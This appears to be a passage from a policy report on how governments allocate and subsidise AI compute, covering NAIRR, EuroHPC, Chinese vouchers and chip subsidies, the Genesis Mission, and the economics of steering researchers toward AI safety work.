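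### NAIRR's record and the end of the pilot

The best available comparison of demand with supply, from April 2025, is in *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025), which lists more than 600 requests to NAIRR and 350 approved projects. That suggests NAIRR approved fewer than six in ten, although some requests may have been pending. The ratio understates the shortage if some researchers don't apply because they expect to fail, or if approved projects get fewer hours than they asked for.

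By its second anniversary, NAIRR had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. Bruch reports that it had reached about 900 research teams and educators by September 2026. NSF puts the number of research projects at over 800. These totals don't measure how much compute people got or how many others wanted it.

The San Diego Supercomputer Center's $35 million award, the maximum offered in NSF's call for proposals, pays for an operations centre meant to turn the pilot into a permanent service. NSF will review the centre's performance after 24 months and can renew the award for another five years if money is available.

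The new centre can do little about the shortage. It may not use the award to buy research hardware or to hold competitions for choosing and funding the resources NAIRR offers. If the queue doubles, the centre has to ask agencies and companies for more resources.

Other parts of NSF's budget are set to add some capacity. For the 2027 financial year, NSF asked Congress for $81.45 million to continue building the Leadership-Class Computing Facility, a large academic supercomputer project led by the Texas Advanced Computing Center. It also asked for $655.23 million for AI as a whole, but that includes research and education as well as infrastructure, so it is a poor guide to how many GPU-hours researchers will get. NSF also has about $100 million for regional computing hubs and will make only one award per state or multi-state region. This limit spreads access across the country but excludes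 a second proposal from the same state, even if it is strong.

Donated capacity is important to NAIRR but less dependable than government capacity, because companies contribute voluntarily. Antypas counted 266 projects using resources from government agencies and 172 using resources from industry, with some using both. In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Nvidia as "on pause", while IBM, Microsoft and Voltage Park were still offering theirs. Researchers whose code depends on a paused service have to move their code elsewhere or wait for the service to resume.

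### How other countries ration compute

Governments elsewhere combine price and review in different ways. The table uses descriptions from November 2024 in *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (Davies and Vipra, 2024).

| Scheme | Form of support | Who qualifies | Main basis for selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC, which runs the EU's AI Factories | Public supercomputers, free for research projects | Organisations in the EU or participating states | Research proposals, with publication required; a new focus on AI training in strategic sectors |
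| UK AI Research Resource | Publicly funded supercomputers and cloud services | Mainly academics, with selected industry partners | Research merit |
| India's national programmes | About $600 million in subsidies for GPUs | Companies, start-ups and universities | Market-based allocation with government oversight and a ban on resale |
| City vouchers in China | 40 to 50 per cent off the cost of compute | AI start-ups and researchers, usually in the province or city | Location and local rules |

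The British and American schemes rely most on expert judgement. EuroHPC does too, but it reserves half of its capacity for researchers across the EU and lets member states control the rest, so a project that doesn't suit one set of priorities may suit another. The AI Factories, which are centres that help companies and researchers train AI models on EuroHPC's machines, also create competition between fields. Davies and Vipra report that EuroHPC was redeploying existing resources to support AI training. This leaves less capacity for scientists who would have used the same machines for something else.

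India gives companies a larger role, as suppliers and users of compute. Officials still have to decide who is eligible for IndiaAI programme vouchers, and people Davies and Vipra interviewed said it was hard to set suitable criteria and distribute the compute fairly.

A discount also screens out some of the projects that the full price would. With half off a market price of $3 an hour, project C's team would pay $1.50 for an hour it values at $1.20, so it wouldn't apply. The teams behind A and B still would. But if A's team has only $5,000, it can buy 3,333 hours, a third of what it needs. A discount therefore works best for a start-up with some money, and free access works best for a university group with none.

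### Which research the rules favour

NAIRR's tests of readiness favour teams that have done similar work before. Michael and Middelkoop list failure to show readiness for the proposed scale among the common reasons for rejection, and they suggest experience at similar scales as the test. This makes sense for the operator, because another team could have used the hours that a struggling team wastes.

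Allocating compute by expected value can favour a project that would be worth less if completed. Suppose an experienced team has a 90 per cent chance of completing work worth $35,000, and a new team has a 50 per cent chance of completing work worth $60,000. The expected values are $31,500 and $30,000, so the experienced team gets the compute hours. The new team then applies next year with no more experience than before. If a start-up allocation raised its chance of success to 60 per cent, its project's expected value would rise to $36,000 and it would win.

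That route can take more than seven months: two weeks for a decision on the start-up allocation, three months of testing, three months for a decision on the full request and three weeks of set-up. Most of these are upper limits, and some teams will be faster. A team with good measurements from earlier work can skip the start-up stage and begin within about four months. The delay is worse in AI than in many sciences, because the models a team wanted to study may be out of date by then.

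The 12-month limit suits projects that consist of many short experiments. A group that wants to train a series of models over three years has to apply again and can't promise its staff that compute will be available. NAIRR partly eases this problem by allowing supplements and more than one active project per researcher.

The size of awards matters at least as much as their length. By the usual rule of thumb, training a language model takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training text. Assuming an H100 chip does 400 trillion useful operations per second, training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 58,000 GPU-hours, which is within the range of a large research request. Training a model ten times as big on ten times as much text takes about 5.8 million GPU-hours.

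The federally supported machines on NAIRR's list include about 1,360 H100-generation chips, spread over five systems. Even if linking them were practical, the larger training run would occupy all of them for six months. An agency that wants to serve hundreds of teams can't approve such a project, so it will mostly fund work on smaller models, changes to existing models, and tests.

This is partly an advantage for safety research, since much useful testing needs no new large model. But it limits what publicly supported researchers can learn about how safety changes with scale. Most of these awards are only large enough for work on small models, and Canale showed that measurements on small models can underestimate how fast the compute needed for safety grows.

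Some officials have argued for fewer, larger awards. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge National Laboratory favoured choosing a small number of large NAIRR projects through a consortium, as supercomputer centres did for urgent research during the COVID-19 pandemic. Antypas also lists consortia as a possible need at the largest scales. One million GPU-hours can support 100 projects of 10,000 hours each or one project that uses them all. The large project is better only if its results are worth more than those of the 100 smaller ones combined, and a mistake in choosing it wastes far more compute than a mistake in choosing one of them.

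The US Department of Energy's leadership-computing programmes favour jobs that fill a large part of a machine. The argument for this is that smaller computers can run small jobs, while only a few machines can run the largest ones. However, the rule treats projects differently even when their total use is the same. Suppose one team trains a model on 4,000 GPUs for ten hours, and another runs 4,000 separate ten-hour tests on one GPU each. Both use 40,000 GPU-hours, but only the first has a job that fills much of the machine.

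This rule favors training and large simulations over work that splits easily into small pieces, such as testing a model on thousands of separate problems. It also gives researchers a reason to make their jobs larger than the science requires. A team running such tests could use other machines, so the rule does little harm as long as those machines have room.

### Alternatives to the queue

**Small user fees.** At 50 cents an hour, a team would pay $5,000 for 10,000 hours, and another $5,000 if it asked for 10,000 more just in case. In the three-project example, this fee would not remove C, whose hours are worth $12,000 to it. That would take a fee above $1.20 an hour. Fees high enough to sort projects by value also start to exclude the people whom free compute is meant to help, unless a grant covers the cost. If a grant does cover it, the fee works only if the researcher can spend unused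 grant money on something else, because otherwise the extra hours still cost the researcher nothing.

**Exchangeable credits.** An agency can give each team a budget of credits and let it choose between machines. If faster chips use more credits, the team has to consider whether it needs the fastest one. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada has had a unit of this kind, the Reference GPU Unit, since 2024. It assigns each GPU model a rate based on performance, and the Alliance uses it to allocate and charge for GPU time. A fixed scale like this doesn't respond to demand, so one machine can have a long queue while a similar one stands idle.

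Letting teams trade credits would go further. Suppose A, B and C each receive 5,000 hours and C sells its hours to A for $2 each. C receives $10,000 for hours worth $6,000 to it, a gain of $4,000. A pays $10,000 for hours worth $30,000 to it, a gain of $20,000. The total gain is $24,000, and no reviewer has to know what the hours are worth to either team. But people may then apply for compute just to sell it, which is a good reason for India's ban on resale. An agency could instead let teams trade hours now for hours later, but not for cash. This would help a team whose project is late, but it would do little for A if C has no use for hours later.

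Voucher holders buy compute from commercial suppliers, so they don't have to wait for a place on a particular public machine. This suits users who need a few GPUs at short notice. Davies and Vipra found that most researchers and start-ups need small clusters of GPUs for development work, and experts told them that AI projects often need compute on demand, without having to bid for time on a large shared system. Vouchers still have to be rationed, but the limit is the fund's budget rather than a machine's capacity. At a market price of $3 an hour, a $3 million fund covers one million hours if it pays the full price and two million if it pays half, and someone has to decide who gets them.

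**Spot and forward markets.** The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed financial markets for compute like those for commodities such as oil. In a spot market, a buyer pays the current price for compute for immediate use. In a forward market, the buyer and seller agree now on a price for compute to be used later. A lab could, for instance, lock in 10,000 hours of compute for next March at $2.80 an hour and plan a project around them without signing a multi-year contract. A public operator could also use the market price to estimate how much others would pay for the hours it gives away.

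Such markets need a standard product, but hours of compute are not interchangeable. An hour on an H100 with fast links to hundreds of other chips is worth much more to someone training a large model than an hour on an isolated one. Buyers with medical or other sensitive data also care where the machine is and who can access it. A team without money would still need a grant to buy compute. A market would make that grant more useful, but the funder would still have to choose whom to support.

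Under any of these arrangements, funders still have to judge research whose benefits go mostly to the public. The arrangements are better at stopping people from asking for hours they don't need, and at moving hours between projects a funder has already chosen to support. Combining reviewed grants with a modest charge in credits would keep most of that benefit without excluding poor labs.

### The objection that suppliers benefit most

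A few companies dominate the AI hardware and cloud markets, so public money for compute tends to go to them. Davies and Vipra use the term "value capture" for the risk that public investment mainly benefits private interests. In NAIRR, for example, all the conventional GPU clusters listed by Dahan and colleagues use Nvidia chips. Companies that donate compute introduce researchers to their own platforms, and those researchers may later become paying customers.

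One reply is that labs have to get chips from someone, and a seller's profit doesn't show that the subsidy failed. Suppose a government buys one million GPU-hours at $3 each and the supplier makes 60 cents of profit on each, or $600,000 in total. If the hours support research worth $5 million that would not otherwise have happened, the public still gets more value than the $3 million it spent.

If the recipients would have bought 800,000 of those hours themselves, the result is much worse for the public, and the recipients gain the most, saving $2.4 million. The supplier sells only 200,000 more hours and gains $120,000. Concern about suppliers can therefore distract from crowding out, which is often the bigger loss.

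This reply depends on the price staying at $3. That is a reasonable assumption for a scheme as small as NAIRR, but a less safe one for a national voucher scheme in a country with few suppliers, who can raise prices when many customers have vouchers.

The reply also doesn't address dependence. A government that pays for researchers to use a few companies' products may strengthen those companies' market position, even if it gets good research at a fair price. Davies and Vipra, in their later survey, warn that publicly run AI machines can entrench monopolies unless governments also act to shape the market. They recommend keeping compute policy away from industry lobbying, using public purchasing as part of a wider industrial strategy, and considering conditions on users' access. In practice, the most common conditions are open publication and particular licences, and governments seldom ask for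 a share of the profits.

Another option is to buy from smaller suppliers. NAIRR offers specialised AI chips from Cerebras, SambaNova, Graphcore, Groq and Intel alongside its Nvidia clusters, and India has tried to build a network of smaller data centres. Researchers may have to change code written for CUDA, the software that runs Nvidia's GPUs, before it works on another company's chip. Davies and Vipra also note that nobody has yet invested very large sums in a decentralised network at national scale.

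The objection is stronger against vouchers and donated credits than against publicly owned machines. A chip maker profits from selling a public machine, but afterwards the agency decides who uses it and on what terms. With vouchers, the government has to keep paying the market price, and with donated credits, the company can stop donating.

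## Which AI capabilities government support has favoured

Much government support for AI has gone to language models that anyone can download and study, AI for scientific research, domestically made chips, and systems for surveillance and defence. Governments have provided free compute, research contracts, cheap electricity and access to their own data.

It is easy to find out what the recipients built but much harder to tell what they would have built without government support. Only the research on Chinese facial recognition has a good comparison group. In the other cases, the best evidence is who else was doing similar work and whether anyone else had a reason to fund it.

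### Open and national-language models

In 2022, the BigScience Workshop, a research collaboration, trained the 176-billion-parameter language model BLOOM on the French public supercomputer Jean Zay. GENCI, the national agency for high-performance computing, granted the computing time. Training took about three and a half months on 384 Nvidia A100 chips, or roughly one million GPU-hours. *BLOOM* (2022) also acknowledges private support. The AI company Hugging Face provided storage and some compute for development and smaller models, and CoreWeave and EleutherAI donated compute for many of the tests.

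BLOOM learned from text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. In English it did about as well as OpenAI's original GPT-3, which was two years older, but worse than newer commercial models trained to follow instructions.

Researchers would probably have gained access to a model of this size without the public compute, since Meta had offered them OPT, with 175 billion parameters, two months earlier. But OPT worked mainly in English, and no company had much reason to train such a large model on Basque or Yoruba. The public compute probably affected the choice of languages more than the size of the model.

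Switzerland has since gone further in the same direction. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) presents two open models built by the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS. The larger has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,800 languages, with about 40 per cent of the text not in English. A training run of this size takes about 4.4 million GPU-hours by the rule of thumb used earlier for H100 chips, not counting crashes and restarts. Switzerland therefore gave one model enough computing time to support hundreds of smaller projects.

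Apertus competes well with other open models on multilingual tests, but it came out a month after OpenAI's GPT-5 and was far behind it in mathematics and programming. Companies already offered capable models to download, but they seldom release their training data. The Apertus team did, which allows safety researchers to check whether a model's behaviour comes from its training data. They can't do this with weights alone. Few customers would pay for open training data or better Romansh, so these are the parts of the project that most needed public money.

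### AI for science

The Department of Energy (DOE) runs the Genesis Mission, the US government's flagship programme for AI in science, which President Trump launched in November 2025. FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams* describes the first call for proposals, which offered $293 million for work on 26 set challenges. Small teams could expect $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, while large teams' projects were to run for three years.

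DOE chose the first 278 Genesis Mission projects in July 2026. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits 4, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Companies much more often take part as partners, and they make up 157 of the 342 participating institutions. The largest project will receive $60 million over three years to use AI to build nuclear facilities faster and run them at lower cost.

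In October, the Department of Energy (DOE) added 12 awards for larger projects, worth $159 million in total, or about $13 million each. DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the first-year total at 297 projects. Most of the new projects involve specialised tools, although the announcement's title refers to "super intelligence". Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, will build a detailed simulation of its fusion demonstration device. A team at the University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold and use it to train models. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* also describes a Fermilab project that aims to cut the time to design specialised chips from months to minutes, and one at Argonne National Laboratory to write and test software for supercomputers.

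The teams also get time on DOE's supercomputers and access to AI models supplied by industry partners. Genesis therefore mainly pays scientists to apply AI and to build models for particular fields. It does little to help produce the next general-purpose model, though it gives the companies that make such models a new group of users.

How much of this work would have happened anyway varies by project. Commonwealth Fusion Systems has a commercial reason to simulate its own machine, so DOE may be paying for some work the company would have funded itself. MIT's project on the basic particles of matter has no obvious customer. Darío Gil, who leads the Genesis Mission, said that the teams behind the 12 larger projects had already shown what was possible. That is a sensible reason to fund them further, but it also means their work began before the awards.

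It is too early to judge the results, since a nine-month project chosen in late July 2026 won't finish before late April 2027. DOE's call drew the largest response in its history, and the department could eventually learn a lot from what the rejected applicants do next. If they do much the same work with other money, the awards changed less than the number of projects suggests.

### Home-made chips in China

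Chinese cities subsidise the use of compute with vouchers. Shenzhen's scheme is worth 500 million yuan (about $68 million) a year and covers up to half the cost of renting compute, or 60 per cent for start-ups, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese cities offer subsidies to boost access to the computing power*. Huxiu's *当算力变成消费券* (2026) puts Shanghai's vouchers at 600 million yuan a year, Guiyang's at 140 million and Wuhan's at 100 million. Single vouchers are typically worth $140,000 to $200,000, according to FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025). At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, a $170,000 voucher that covers half the cost supports about 113,000 GPU-hours, enough to train the 7-billion-parameter model in the earlier example about twice.

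The smallest teams often can't get a voucher. One district of Wuhan requires applicants to have either 20 staff or revenue of 5 million yuan in the previous year, which Huxiu says rules out most teams of fewer than ten people. Many vouchers also work only on local platforms, and a firm may spend as much adapting its software as it saves with the voucher. Some firms may claim money for computing they never used.

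Vouchers like these affect the choice of chip only indirectly, through what the local platforms have installed, but other subsidies openly favour Chinese chips. In late 2025, Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered to pay up to half of the electricity bills of data centres that use Chinese AI chips, and excluded those still running Nvidia's advanced chips, according to investingLive's *China offers big power subsidies to boost local AI chips* (2025), which cites a Financial Times report. Guizhou also pays up to 30 per cent of the price of Chinese AI chips for new computing centres, according to cnyes' *國家出手 中國補貼國產AI晶片 最高補助30%*.

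These discounts are large, but they have to offset a large gap between Chinese and imported chips. UDN's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶* cites July 2026 Goldman Sachs estimates that Chinese chips do only 10 to 30 per cent as much computing per watt as imported ones, and that a unit of computing capacity costs two to four times as much to install. The table applies the discounts to these estimates. It assumes that everyone pays the same price for electricity and that chips make up the whole cost of installation, which overstates the effect of the 30 per cent subsidy.

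| Cost per unit of computing (imported chip = 1) | Chinese chip, best case | Chinese chip, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, full price | 3.3 | 10 |
| Electricity, half price | 1.7 | 5 |
| Installation, full price | 2 | 4 |
| Installation, 30 per cent off | 1.4 | 2.8 |

Even with both subsidies, the Chinese chip costs more to install and run, so a company with a free choice would still buy the imported chip. Halving the electricity bill would bring the Chinese chip's running costs down to the imported chip's level only if it did at least half as much computing per watt.

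Chinese companies can't freely choose which chips they use. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025) reports that the United States restricts exports of advanced chips and that Beijing banned certain Nvidia chips in September 2025. The electricity discounts came after companies had complained about the running costs of Chinese chips, according to Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025). This order of events suggests that the restrictions were the main reason companies changed chips, and that the discounts compensated them for the cost. Goldman Sachs expected Chinese chips to make up more than half of the AI chips shipped in China in 2026, and most of that shift would probably have happened without the discounts.

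Support for building computing centres has had a clearer effect, though not always a useful one. The Chinese blog post *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026) reports that China had more than 500 AI computing centres in use by June 2026 and nearly 400 more under construction or planned. A research institute at the server maker Inspur estimates that the operating centres use about 30 per cent of their capacity on average. Figures from a government research academy are similar. In 2025, users took up 1.4 billion of the 3.8 billion chip-hours available, and the unused hours equal about 274,000 chips idle all year.

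赛格大道 attributes the low use of some computing centres to the targets that local officials have to meet. These count investment, racks and total computing power, whereas companies care about the cost of useful work. An official can therefore meet every target with a centre that has few customers. At one site in western China, a new hall for 100,000 Chinese chips is less than 20 per cent full.

The type of chip is part of the problem. Huxiu's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) explains that most Chinese chips can run AI models but lack the mature software tools that make Nvidia's chips efficient to work with. It also says that in 2023 and 2024 local governments planned many centres for training large models, whereas most firms now want to adapt or run existing ones. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) also finds that advanced capacity is short while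 older and weaker capacity goes unused. This explains how Alibaba's chief executive could say that hardly a chip in its cloud was idle.

Some analysts dispute that China has built too much. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) tracked more than 1,000 data centre facilities and call it a lazy assumption that they are empty. The two sides may be measuring different things, since a company can rent a whole hall and leave its chips idle, and a hall can stand empty because the chips haven't arrived. Goldman Sachs cited the chip shortage as one reason customers were slow to fill new space. Huxiu itself rejects a widely repeated claim that 80 per cent of Chinese data centres are idle, because the figure combines ordinary data centres with AI centres.

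Some of the idle centres would not exist without public support, since no company would have built them for so few customers, but they are still a poor use of money. Vouchers make more sense where such centres already exist, because an extra user displaces nobody. They do much less for a start-up that needs advanced chips because, as the analyst Charlie Chai points out in OODA Loop's *China offers AI computing vouchers to its underpowered start-ups*, a voucher helps with cost but doesn't make chips less scarce.

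### Surveillance and defence

Chinese police forces hire private companies to analyse video from street cameras. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) asked whether the data these companies see through this work also helps them make products for other customers, such as shops that want to track people through their stores. The government support here is data, which the companies can't buy elsewhere in similar amounts.

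The three economists identified 7,837 Chinese firms that work on facial recognition and searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for the firms' names. They counted new products using the software records that Chinese firms must file with the government. A text classifier sorted the products into commercial, government and general-use software.

Beraja and colleagues studied firms whose first government contract was with a public security agency, and compared the 387 whose contracts were data-rich with the 532 whose contracts were data-scarce. They called a contract data-rich if the agency's area had an above-median number of modern surveillance cameras per person, and data-scarce if it had fewer. Comparing firms that won contracts with firms that didn't would have been misleading, because stronger firms win more contracts.

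They then estimated this equation, with separate values of β₁ and β₂ for each half-year before and after the contract:

software products = β₁ × (half-year × data-rich) + β₂ × (half-year) + firm effect + period effect + error

β₂ is the change in output around a data-scarce contract, and β₁ is the extra change around a data-rich one. The firm effect removes lasting differences between companies, such as better management. The period effect removes changes that affected the whole industry at once, such as a new national policy. Three years after the contract, the estimates were as follows.

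| Products added | Data-scarce contract | Data-rich contract | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial software | 5.8 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| Government software | 5.6 | 8.5 | 2.9 |

The difference is 20.2 per cent of earlier output for commercial software and 51.9 per cent for government software. The firms made more of both, rather than neglecting their commercial products to serve the police.

The main threat to this result is that firms with data-rich contracts were older, had more capital and had already made more software. But the two groups' output trends did not differ significantly before the contract. The estimate also changed little when Beraja and colleagues allowed for firms' earlier strength, the value of the contract and local wealth, or left out Beijing and Shanghai, where political connections may matter most. It also held for firms whose first contract was outside their home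 province. The measure of output is rougher, because the classifier used to identify a product's intended customers had a median accuracy of only 72 per cent, and a count of products doesn't measure their quality. However, the effect also appeared when the researchers counted only major releases.

This evidence is much better than what exists for the other kinds of support, but it shows only what more data adds for a firm that already has a police contract. Commercial software grew about three-quarters as much after a data-scarce contract as after a data-rich one. The evidence also does not show that the industry as a whole produced more, because favoured firms may have discouraged others from entering, as Beraja and colleagues acknowledge. In a summary on VoxChina, they argue that the Chinese state's interest in surveillance fits well with promoting AI but may reduce privacy. The people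 on camera would lose that privacy, and neither the police nor the firms have to pay for the loss.

In the United States, defence money has gone both to specialised systems and to the general-purpose models of the largest AI companies. For the 2026 financial year, the Department of Defense requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems such as drones. The department is the main buyer of many of these systems, so without it much of their development would not happen.

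In July 2025, the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Even the full amount would cover only about 2 per cent of Anthropic's compute costs for the first half of 2026. Anthropic would have trained its general-purpose models without the contract, which mainly pays to adapt them for military use.

A government can still put pressure on a company even when it is only a minor customer. Anthropic had a dispute with the Department of Defense in February 2026, and a federal government-wide ban followed. DOE then began reviewing its own use of Anthropic's products, according to FedScoop, even though the company had been one of the Genesis Mission's first industry partners.

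### Could public compute speed up dangerous capabilities?

Public compute might lead to dangerous capabilities sooner. A government that pays for training runs, chips or better scientific models increases total capability research, and if it presents its programme as part of a contest with another country, that country may respond.

For publicly trained language models, the scale is too small for this to be a serious concern. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, training the larger Apertus model would cost about $13 million. Anthropic spent about that much on compute every six hours in the first half of 2026. Apertus also adds little to what a malicious user could already do, because anyone can download much stronger models from Chinese companies, such as Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3.

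Compute vouchers are also small next to private spending. Shanghai and Shenzhen together offer about $150 million in vouchers a year, while UDN reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis expects four large Chinese technology companies to invest about $100 billion in 2026. Subsidised electricity could cost the public much more than vouchers. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. At an assumed price of 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, a subsidy covering half its bill would cost about 1.75 billion yuan, more than the two cities' vouchers combined.

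Most public programmes also fund capabilities other than those that worry safety researchers. A model that tunes a particle accelerator, for example, can't plan a cyberattack. But narrow capabilities, and ones that need little compute, can still be harmful. A government can use facial recognition to track its critics without a large language model. Two of the Genesis projects, tools for designing enzymes and predicting RNA structures, are useful for medicine and farming, but some tools of this kind could also help someone design a harmful biological agent. A small award doesn't rule out that risk, so the funder has to review what each tool can do, and who will have access to it, before the team releases it.

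Support for chip-making may matter more in the long run, because every kind of AI work can use more chips. For now, China is limited by how many chips its factories can make. 赛格大道 puts demand for Chinese AI chips at more than 4.2 million a year and the output of the main production lines at about 2.6 million. While factories are at full capacity, a subsidy for buyers mostly changes who gets the chips. It also gives chip makers a larger and more certain market, which cnyes argues they need to keep investing in research. If they spend the revenue on more factories and better chips, China will have more compute for both capability and safety research, and American export controls will do less to limit either.

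## How far researchers change direction when funding does

A funder can pay for safety research only if somebody is willing to do it, and most people with the right skills already have other work. Economists have studied how researchers choose their subjects, mostly those working in energy, medicine and defence. In theory, a temporary subsidy can redirect a whole field permanently, but measurements suggest that getting people who have already specialised to change subjects is expensive.

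### Why researchers follow the leading field

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy with dirty technology, such as coal power, which damages the environment, and clean technology, which does not. In each period, every scientist chooses which of the two to work on. A scientist who succeeds improves a machine by a fixed percentage and earns the profit from it for one period. Economists call this directed technical change because profits steer which technologies improve.

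The ratio of expected returns decides what scientists work on:

return to clean ÷ return to dirty = (ηc/ηd) × (pc/pd)^(1/(1−α)) × (Lc/Ld) × (Ac/Ad)

Here η is the chance of success, p is the price of what the sector produces, L is the number of workers who use its machines, and A is how advanced its technology already is. The exponent contains α, the weight of machines (as opposed to labour) in production. The formula includes A because each improvement builds on earlier ones, so the same percentage gain is worth more in an advanced field. Prices have the opposite effect, because the less advanced sector produces less and can charge more.

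Which pull is stronger depends on ε, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily users can replace one kind of technology with the other. If the chances of success are equal, the ratio is roughly (Ac/Ad)^((1−α)(ε−1)). With assumed values of one-third for α and 4 for ε, the exponent is 2, so a technology that is twice as advanced pays four times as much. Without any policy, all the scientists in the model then work on dirty technology, which increases its lead and makes clean research even less attractive.

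### What a subsidy has to overcome

Suppose a year of capability work pays a researcher $300,000 and a year of safety work pays $100,000 (all figures here are assumed). A 200 per cent subsidy for safety work makes the pay equal, and a larger one moves the researcher towards safety. If nobody acts and the ratio of capability pay to safety pay grows by 10 per cent a year, capability work pays 4.83 times as much after five years, and the subsidy then has to exceed about 383 per cent.

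The subsidy can stop once safety work pays as much as capability work without it. If everyone works on safety while the subsidy runs, as assumed in the table, safety pay rises by 10 per cent a year and capability pay does not change.

| | Start now | Start in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Capability pay as a multiple of safety pay | 3 | 4.83 |
| Subsidy needed at the start | 200% | 383% |
| Years until safety work needs no subsidy | 12 | 17 |
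| Total subsidy per researcher | $1.5 million | $4.2 million |

Waiting five years almost triples the cost. Acemoglu and colleagues reach the same general conclusion about clean energy, where delay also prolongs the period of slow economic growth while clean technology catches up.

In the model, a tax on the profits of dirty research works as well as a subsidy for clean research. In the example above, a tax would have to take two-thirds of capability pay now, or 79 per cent in five years. The best policy in the model combines support for clean research with a separate tax on pollution, because a pollution tax high enough to redirect research by itself would damage the economy too much.

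The subsidy can be temporary only because it moves every researcher out of capability work. If it moves only one in ten, the other nine keep improving capability, and the gap in pay may keep growing. The funder then has to continue paying, probably more each year, to retain the one who moved.

Real researchers also differ from each other, unlike the scientists in the model, who are identical and care only about profit. Someone willing to work on safety for $150,000 needs a subsidy of only 50 per cent. A small fund can recruit such people first, but each further recruit will probably cost more.

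### Are safety and capability substitutes?

In the model, a temporary subsidy has a lasting effect only if clean and dirty technology are substitutes (ε above 1). If they are complements, meaning that users need both together, the less advanced field pays better and attracts scientists until it catches up, so a temporary subsidy doesn't change how scientists are split between the two fields in the long run.

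Unlike solar power, which can replace coal power, a test for deception can't replace an AI model that writes programs, so safety and capability look more like complements. For complements, the economic model would predict that safety research catches up by itself as stronger systems make it more valuable, which is too optimistic because it assumes that the people who do the research are paid for its value. When most of the protection goes to outsiders, a shortage of safety work may not raise what anyone earns from supplying it.

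The comparison with energy works better for two ways of building AI that compete for the same customers, one of which is easier to check and control. A temporary subsidy might help the safer method catch up, and companies would then choose it for their own reasons. But the subsidy may not be enough if the two methods are only weak substitutes. In the energy model, when substitution is weak (ε between 1 and 1.5, if α is one-third), the subsidy redirects research, but dirty production keeps growing and the environmental disaster still happens.

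The main version of the model also has no spillovers between the two fields. Acemoglu and colleagues note that their qualitative results still hold with some spillovers, under certain conditions. In AI the spillovers are large, since safety researchers study the models that capability researchers build, and methods like reinforcement learning from human feedback are useful in both fields. Money for one field therefore advances the other too, which makes the gap between them harder to close.

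### What it costs to move a scientist

Scientists in the model can change fields without difficulty. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated how difficult switching is in practice, using data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of biomedical research. NIH lets most applicants choose their own subject, but it also issues targeted calls for proposals on narrow topics such as brain tumours in children. A call typically offers $2 million to $3 million.

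Myers used software to score how similar each scientist's earlier papers were to the text of each funding call. Two texts score higher if they share many terms, especially rare ones. He then looked at who applied. If a scientist ignores a generous call on a distant topic but enters a smaller competition on a familiar one, that choice helps show how much money it would take to make the distant topic worthwhile. The estimates account for the number of likely competitors, since more competitors make a call less attractive.

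Myers found that moving researchers one standard deviation further from their earlier work takes about four times as much expected funding. He illustrates the distance with a team that tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A close next project would be a dengue vaccine trial in the same animals, and a more typical one would be a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. These projects look nearly the same to an outsider, but the team would want four times as much expected funding to choose the DNA vaccine over the dengue trial.

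An earlier version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts the extra cost at $1 million a year, which implies a starting point of about $330,000. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, puts the cost of a 30 per cent change of direction at roughly $4 million. That is more than any common NIH grant pays and more than the whole budget of a typical targeted call.

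These are expected amounts, so the chance of winning matters as much as the size of the grant. If a scientist had, for example, a 10 per cent chance of winning a $1 million grant, the expected funding would be $100,000. The funder could quadruple this by raising the grant to $4 million or the chance to 40 per cent. A call that attracts hundreds of applicants for a few awards therefore gives scientists little incentive to change topic, even if the awards are large.

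Targeted calls still get applicants because some scientists already work close to the topic. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that similarity to past work influenced who applied much more than the money on offer did. Being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A funder that counts applications may therefore think it has redirected a field when it has mostly found people already working on the subject.

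Myers also tested whether winning a grant changes what scientists do. He compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years, which is evidence against a lasting change from one temporary grant. This comparison can't detect changes among the losers, who may have shifted their work while preparing proposals.

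Getting scientists to change topic is expensive because single pieces of biomedical equipment often cost more than $100,000, specialised knowledge loses some of its value, and scientists have preferences about what they study. NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted calls to fill gaps in their portfolio. Scientists may have been avoiding some of these topics, in which case part of the money needed to attract them is for doing unpopular work, and a popular topic equally far from their own would not require it. This is less of a problem for judging AI safety funding, which also tries to fill gaps.

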